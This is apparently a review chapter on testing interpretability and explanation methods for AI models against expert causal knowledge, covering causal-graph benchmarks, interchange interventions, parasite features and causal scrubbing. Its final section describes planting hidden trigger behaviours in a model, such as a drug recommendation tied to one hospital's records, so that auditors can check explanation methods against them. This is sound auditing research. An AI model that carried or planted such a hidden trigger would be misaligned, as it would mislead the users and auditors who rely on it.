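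Researchers can also test a model on graphs published after its training data end. Srivastava and colleagues collected four such graphs that experts had helped to make. On the graph about Alzheimer's disease, a model working without data had an F1 score of 0.54, compared with 0.93 on the Asia graph. Using the model's graph to guide a standard algorithm raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67. On the other three graphs, the model alone scored 0.60, 0.31 and 0.05.

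Memorization may not explain the whole gap between 0.93 and 0.54. The five experts who contributed to the Alzheimer's graph disagreed a good deal, and the graph kept any arrow that at least two of them supported, so a human newcomer might also score poorly against it. A new graph can also end up in the training data of later models. Li and colleagues used the same Alzheimer's graph in 2026, when GPT-5.5 could easily have seen it in training. GPT-5.5 did fairly well on it alone, but we can't tell from the score whether it had become better at the task or had seen the answer.

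Before testing a model, some researchers now check whether it has already learned the benchmark graphs. Kumar and colleagues gave each model a description of a graph's subject and a reference to its source, then asked it to list the graph's variables. They flagged five of 72 model-graph pairs, all involving a version of Asia. Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, ran a similar check and reported results on the Sachs network separately because of the risk that their model had already learned it.

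### When models share the same mistakes

A fresh graph doesn't protect against errors that models share. Suppose one model explains its predictions and another writes the answer key, and each gets 80 of 100 possible causal effects right. If their errors are independent, they will agree on about 68 of the 100 (64 that both get right and four that both get wrong). If they make exactly the same 20 errors, they will agree on all 100, and the explanations will get a perfect score despite being no more accurate. Using a third model as the grader wouldn't reveal these errors if it made them too.

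Havaldar and colleagues' benchmark comes fairly close to this arrangement. OpenAI models drafted the criteria, graded the explanations and wrote some of them, although human experts revised the criteria.

Evidence suggests that models share errors. *EconCausal* (2025) collected the direction of causal effects from 5,006 papers in economics and finance. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, picked out effects that supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would predict differently, such as the effect of a minimum wage on hiring. They asked 20 models what the studies had found. Seventeen were more accurate when the finding matched what supporters of intervention would expect. Average accuracy was 70.3% in those cases and 59.8% when the finding matched the pro-market view. The gap was still 9.5 percentage points after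 the researchers matched the questions for difficulty.

This may come from the models having learned which kind of result is more common, rather than from ideology. The findings favored the interventionist side 58% of the time, and the models' answers did so 60% of the time. For an evaluator, it matters more that the errors tend to go the same way than why they do. Using models from different companies would help only partly, since the 17 models came from several developers. Two Claude models leaned slightly in the other direction.

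Saklad and colleagues checked their grading for a related problem, favoritism. Four language models gave similar scores to the same graphs, and the DeepSeek model they used as the main judge didn't favor graphs by another DeepSeek model. This is evidence against favoritism, but judges can also agree because they share a misconception. For a stronger check, they supplied the variables' names in one test so that a program could compare the arrows without a language model. The program ranked the tested models in much the same order as the judges had.

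An evaluator needs some answers that didn't come from a language model to detect errors that the answer key shares with the model being explained. These could come from trials, or from experts who haven't seen the draft written by the key's model. For a graph with 50 variables, an expert could judge 50 of the arrows that the model drew and 50 that it left out. The two groups should be sampled separately because most pairs of variables have no arrow, so a random sample of all pairs would contain few of the model's positive claims. The evaluator could then check whether the model being explained makes the same mistakes as the one that wrote the key. The compatibility test for experts' statements could also expose incompatible claims, but it could miss a shared mistake that is consistent with the rest of the key.

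## Can expert causal knowledge test explanations of large models?

Experts' knowledge of causes in the world can't show how a network gets from its input to its output, but experts can propose an algorithm that the network might follow. For example, a clinician might suspect that a sepsis model first counts a patient's signs of inflammation and then bases its prediction on the count. This hypothesis is also a causal graph, with the count as a mediator, but it describes the model rather than the disease. If experiments on the network contradict it, the clinician was wrong about the model but may still be right about sepsis.

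The theory behind such experiments is called causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that in one sense we already know every causal fact about a network, because we can read all its weights. Researchers can also measure and change any part of a network exactly, which they can't do with the weather or an economy. Karimi therefore describes research on networks' internals as successful causal discovery, but adds that nobody can follow billions of parts. The aim of causal abstraction is to find a short algorithm whose variables match groups of the network's internal values and respond to changes in the same way.

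### Swapping internal states

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. A person might add the first two and then the third, so the hypothesis is that the network stores the sum of the first two somewhere. To test one location, the experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), then runs it on (1, 2, 3) again but overwrites the state at that location with the state from (4, 5, 6). If that location stores the sum, the network now adds 4 + 5 to 3 and outputs 12 instead of 6. This procedure is called an interchange intervention.

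A single swap can mislead, because a network that adds the last two numbers first would also output 12 (1 + 5 + 6). The table shows the outputs for different possible contents of the location, and for a second donor input.

| What the location holds | Output with a state from (4, 5, 6) | Output with a state from (9, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| First + second number | 12 | 17 |
| Second + third number | 12 | 10 |
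| First + third number | 12 | 15 |
| Sum of all three | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues require the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs, which rules out such coincidences. In practice, researchers test many pairs and report the share on which the network and the algorithm agree. We will call this share the swap accuracy; its technical name is interchange intervention accuracy.

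They also tried the method on a harder task, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis came from a theory of how people can reason with words such as "every" and "not", which compares the sentences phrase by phrase. A model based on BERT got 88% of the answers right, and its internal states partly matched the theory. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no such match.

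A network may spread a variable over many neurons. Suppose one neuron holds a + b and another holds a − b. For an input with a = 1 and b = 2, the neurons hold 3 and −1. For a donor input with a = 5 and b = 7, they hold 12 and −2. To swap only a, the experimenter has to work out a and b from the neurons, replace a with 5, keep b at 2 and convert back, which gives 7 and 3. Copying either neuron from the donor would change both variables.

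An alignment map converts between neurons and variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one by adjusting a rotation of the network's internal values until swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this approach to Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can test such tools on a network whose mechanism they already know before trusting them on an unfamiliar one. *Tracr* (2023) compiles programs into transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language designed to describe what transformers can compute. Because the compiler sets the weights, its users know every step of the computation. However, compiled weights may look quite different from trained ones, so a tool that works well on compiled networks could work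 badly on trained networks.

*InterpBench* (2024) addresses this by training networks to contain a given mechanism. It includes 85 transformers based on Tracr programs and one based on a simplified version of a circuit that researchers proposed for GPT-2. That circuit completes sentences such as "Ann and Ben went out, and Ben gave a pear to" with "Ann". Training continued until swap accuracy reached 100% and until swaps outside the intended mechanism never changed the output. Without the second condition, a network could contain the right circuit and still produce its answers some other way.

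Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network on the same sentence task for their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which also uses four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion). One part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits, the connections inside a network that matter most for a task.

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary model, so for these models the benchmark uses a removal-based metric. The evaluator keeps the connections that a method ranks highly and replaces the values on the rest with those from an altered sentence. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one, and 4 points below it when all the values have been replaced. A circuit that scores the right name 2 points above the wrong one has recovered 6 of the 8 points, or 0.75, so its distance from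 the full model is 0.25. The final score averages this distance over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better.

For the network with the known circuit, the score is the probability that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. Higher is better here, and ranking at random would give 0.5.

| Method | Known circuit | Distance, GPT-2 | Distance, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast approximation with gradients averaged over internal values | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
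| Fast approximation, average values as filler | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Fast approximation, altered sentence as filler | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Fast approximation with gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes, which make no interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

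The first method did well in every column, but the rankings of the others varied. Replacing each connection in turn worked best on GPT-2 but was the worst at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results were uneven because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because it can miss effects that appear only when several connections change together.

The choice of filler also matters, as it does when evaluators remove inputs. On GPT-2, using the altered sentence gave much better distances than using average values. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test also uses the altered sentence. On the known circuit, average values did slightly better. This result comes from one small network, so it can't establish a general ranking, but it is a reason to include known circuits whenever possible. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad,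 Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that new methods from three teams did well on the distances, but gives no results for them on the known circuit.

### Looking for experts' variables in language models

The other part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a particular variable from a human-written algorithm. For addition, the variable is the carry. The sum 17 + 25 has a carry of 1 and 30 + 47 has a carry of 0, so if the experimenter replaces the first carry with the second, the network should answer 32 instead of 42.

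The table gives swap accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1, using the best layer for each method. DAS learns its own directions. The next two choose from single neurons or from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents internal states as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The last method swaps the entire internal state at one position.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Entire state |
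|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, questions about colours | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Position of the right answer, school science | 84 | 82 | 67 | 72 |
| Continent of a city | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| Country of a city | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
| Carried one | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

DAS had an advantage because it was the only method that used the human-written algorithm to build its features. The autoencoders did no better than neurons, which is more surprising because researchers often use autoencoders to find features that people can understand.

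Llama adds two-digit numbers correctly almost every time, but no method convincingly located a carry inside it. Mueller and colleagues consider two explanations. The network may add without carrying, in which case the experts' hypothesis is wrong. Or the tool may be inadequate, because the network stores the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

More flexible maps seem like a natural way to find out, but Arad and colleagues warn that such a map may find a variable that the network doesn't have. They report that two of these maps raised the best swap accuracy for a city's country from 64% to 78% and 79%. The simpler of the two did no better than DAS on the carry, and they give no result for the other.

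### How a flexible map can fit almost any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this danger is general. With no limits on the alignment map, nearly any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves it. The proof mainly assumes that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that for each possible output every layer has some state that can produce it, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

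A sufficiently flexible map can carry out the algorithm itself. It can identify the network's input from its internal state, look up what the algorithm would output after a swap, and write a state that makes the network produce that output. The swap test then succeeds even if the network computes its answers in a completely different way from the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also saw this in experiments, when they tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing a sentence with the right name. With a flexible map, they reached 100% swap accuracy on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also found good matches for the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

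The map did not always work on new data. Swap accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. An evaluator can therefore catch some false matches by testing with new names, and can run the same search on an untrained network as a control. For the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, which suggests these maps reflected something real. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument for preferring linear maps.

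Limiting the search to linear maps is safe only if networks store the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do store information this way. The lack of known cases is weak evidence against non-linear storage in large models, because researchers have mostly looked with linear tools.

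### False matches with linear maps

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that linear maps can produce false matches too. It starts with the absurd hypothesis that a language model chooses "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman". No competent model does this, but a swap can make it look as though one does.

Suppose a network's state has two numbers. The first, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and nothing later in the network uses it. The network picks the verb "is" if the second number, n, is negative and "are" if it is positive. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so n is −1 for both. A linear map can rewrite this state as p = g and q = n − 2g.

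| State | g | n | p | q | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | is |
| The woman | 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | is |
| The man, with p from the woman | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | are |
| The woman, with p from the man | −1 | −5 | −1 | −3 | is |

Swapping p from the woman's sentence into the man's changes the verb to "are" because the map joined a direction that separates men from women to an unrelated direction that controls the verb. The swap makes p look like a variable that carries gender to the verb, even though the map created that link. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature and prove that linear maps can always create one if the two directions are clear enough.

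They found such a feature for gender and verbs in Pythia, a language model with about a billion parameters. They then returned to the carried one in Llama 3.1. A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation gave swaps that worked well, which might seem to settle the question in favour of carrying. Their further checks suggest otherwise:

- Removing the two directions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%.
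- Problems with and without a carry both lay in a region where moving the state slightly didn't change the answer. When they repeated the check with a genuine feature, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, each group lay in the region that produces its own kind of verb.
- They could use the same information about carrying to shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which real carrying would not do.

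The first check isn't conclusive on its own, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Together, the checks make it likely that the swaps changed the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use to add. High swap accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good match. An evaluator could also run the search with a few deliberately absurd algorithms. If those pass as easily as the expert's algorithm, the expert's result is little evidence that the model works the way the expert describes.

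### Pitfalls of causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by making every replacement the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is that a part of the network only checks whether a number is at least 3, the experimenter can replace a 5 with any other number from 3 up. The hypothesis passes the test if the model's average error stays the same.

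This average can hide large changes. For example, a model might receive two bits (each 0 or 1) and be meant to output 1 if they differ, but have learned to copy the first bit instead. Someone proposes that it uses only the second bit. Under that hypothesis, the experimenter may replace the first bit at random, which makes the output random too.

| Input | Right answer | Model's output | Error before scrubbing | Average error after scrubbing |
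|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The hypothesis is completely wrong, but it passes because scrubbing makes the model do better on two inputs and worse on the other two. Comparing the model's outputs on each input before and after scrubbing would expose the mistake. Such cancellation is more likely when the model already makes many errors.

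A hypothesis can also pass causal scrubbing because it is too vague. For positive numbers, checking whether x is greater than y gives the same answers as checking whether 1/x is less than 1/y. If the hypothesis treats the whole comparison as a single step, causal scrubbing can't show which calculation the network performs. To find out, an expert has to state the intermediate steps in the hypothesis.

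### Starting from the network

Researchers can also extract an algorithm from the network and ask whether it makes sense. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrite a trained transformer as a RASP program, then use interventions to find a small part of the program that is enough to do the task. The method often recovered a simple program from small transformers that could handle longer inputs than they were trained on. This is good evidence that some trained networks follow algorithms a person could write down. The tasks were simple and had clear rules, such as recognising strings from a formal language.

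*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignment maps can connect the same network to the same algorithm, so even a successful match may not be the only one. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) combines several simple algorithms because a single one may describe a network only partly. For example, an expert choosing between two algorithms for addition may find that each fits the network on some of the inputs.

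### Scientific models and curated databases

Biology may be a better field for testing explanations against expert knowledge, because researchers have recorded what many genes and proteins do. If a model trained on protein sequences has an internal feature that responds to certain proteins, an evaluator can look up what those proteins have in common without drawing a new causal graph for each feature.

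A database records only what people have discovered so far. Suppose feature A responds to 100 proteins and the database lists 60 of them as binding zinc, so its precision appears to be 60%. If another 25 also bind zinc but no one has tested them, the true figure is 85%. Feature B responds to 100 proteins from a well-studied family, of which 80 bind zinc and all 80 are in the database. A is the better detector, but B scores higher because the evaluator has counted A's 25 possible discoveries as errors.

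One remedy is to score features against an old version of the database and then check whether later entries show that the apparent errors were correct. Another is to test a random sample of the apparent errors in a laboratory. It also helps to treat a missing entry as unknown unless someone has looked for the function and not found it.

Related proteins often have similar functions, so a feature that only recognises a protein family will still match many database entries. The evaluator should therefore also compare the feature's matches with those from baselines: a simple search for similar sequences, single neurons, and features from an untrained network. A feature that beats all of these may still play no part in the model's predictions, so the evaluator has to change the feature and see whether the predictions change in the expected way.

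The two lists of genes in Michiels and colleagues' test on immune cells showed that the choice of database can matter as much as gaps in the database.

### General-purpose models

There is no expert graph for most tasks people give general-purpose language models. Nobody has written down the steps a model should follow to comfort a friend or judge a business plan. Experts would probably propose very different steps, and might not even agree on the variables. Mueller and colleagues call the question of which internal units to study "hotly debated", and note that a model's concepts may not match those people use for the same task.

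Their benchmark shows how narrow the testable cases are. Its tasks are short and have a single right answer, and its largest model has 8 billion parameters. Its tests for experts' variables also leave out every example the model gets wrong. An expert's algorithm for correct addition may not help explain why a model sometimes adds incorrectly, which is often what people want to know.

Language models could draft many more hypotheses than experts have time to write. A false arrow in a draft would do less harm than one in an answer key, because the experimenter tests the draft before relying on it. However, the more hypotheses the experimenter tries, the more likely one is to pass by chance. The final test should therefore use new inputs and the same controls for every hypothesis.

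### Planting a behaviour

Developers can plant a behaviour in a model as a substitute for expert knowledge, then check whether an explanation method finds it. For example, they could train a language model to recommend a particular drug whenever a patient's record comes from the referral hospital. They would know what triggers the recommendation, even though no doctor could have predicted it from medical knowledge. Rawal and colleagues' rigged credit models and Zaman and Srivastava's edited facts are small-scale examples of this approach.

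Testing explanations against a rule that developers planted in the model works for models of any size they can train, and it suits the problems auditors worry about, such as hidden discrimination. It also doesn't penalise an explanation for being medically absurd, because the right answer is the absurd rule the developers planted.

However, the developers know only which input should trigger the behaviour, not which internal parts produce it. InterpBench chose the internal mechanism and trained the network until it passed tests for that mechanism. A developer who trains a large model on examples of the drug recommendation lets the training process determine the mechanism. The planted rule can therefore be used to check a statement such as "the hospital made the model recommend this drug", but not a claim about a particular neuron.

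The developers also have to check that the model learned the rule they intended. If most of the referral hospital's records in the training examples are long, the model may have learned to respond to length. The developers can test this by changing the hospital while keeping the length fixed, and vice versa. LIBERTy measures concept effects in a similar way.

A fair test also needs models without the planted behaviour. If a method reports a hospital rule in eight of ten models that have one and in seven of ten that don't, its reports barely help distinguish the two groups.

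Planted behaviours may still be easier to find than natural ones. Brief extra training on one rule could leave a more distinct trace than gradual learning from millions of documents. Developers can make the test harder by mixing examples of the rule into ordinary training data, or by planting the rule in several ways and checking whether the method finds it each time.
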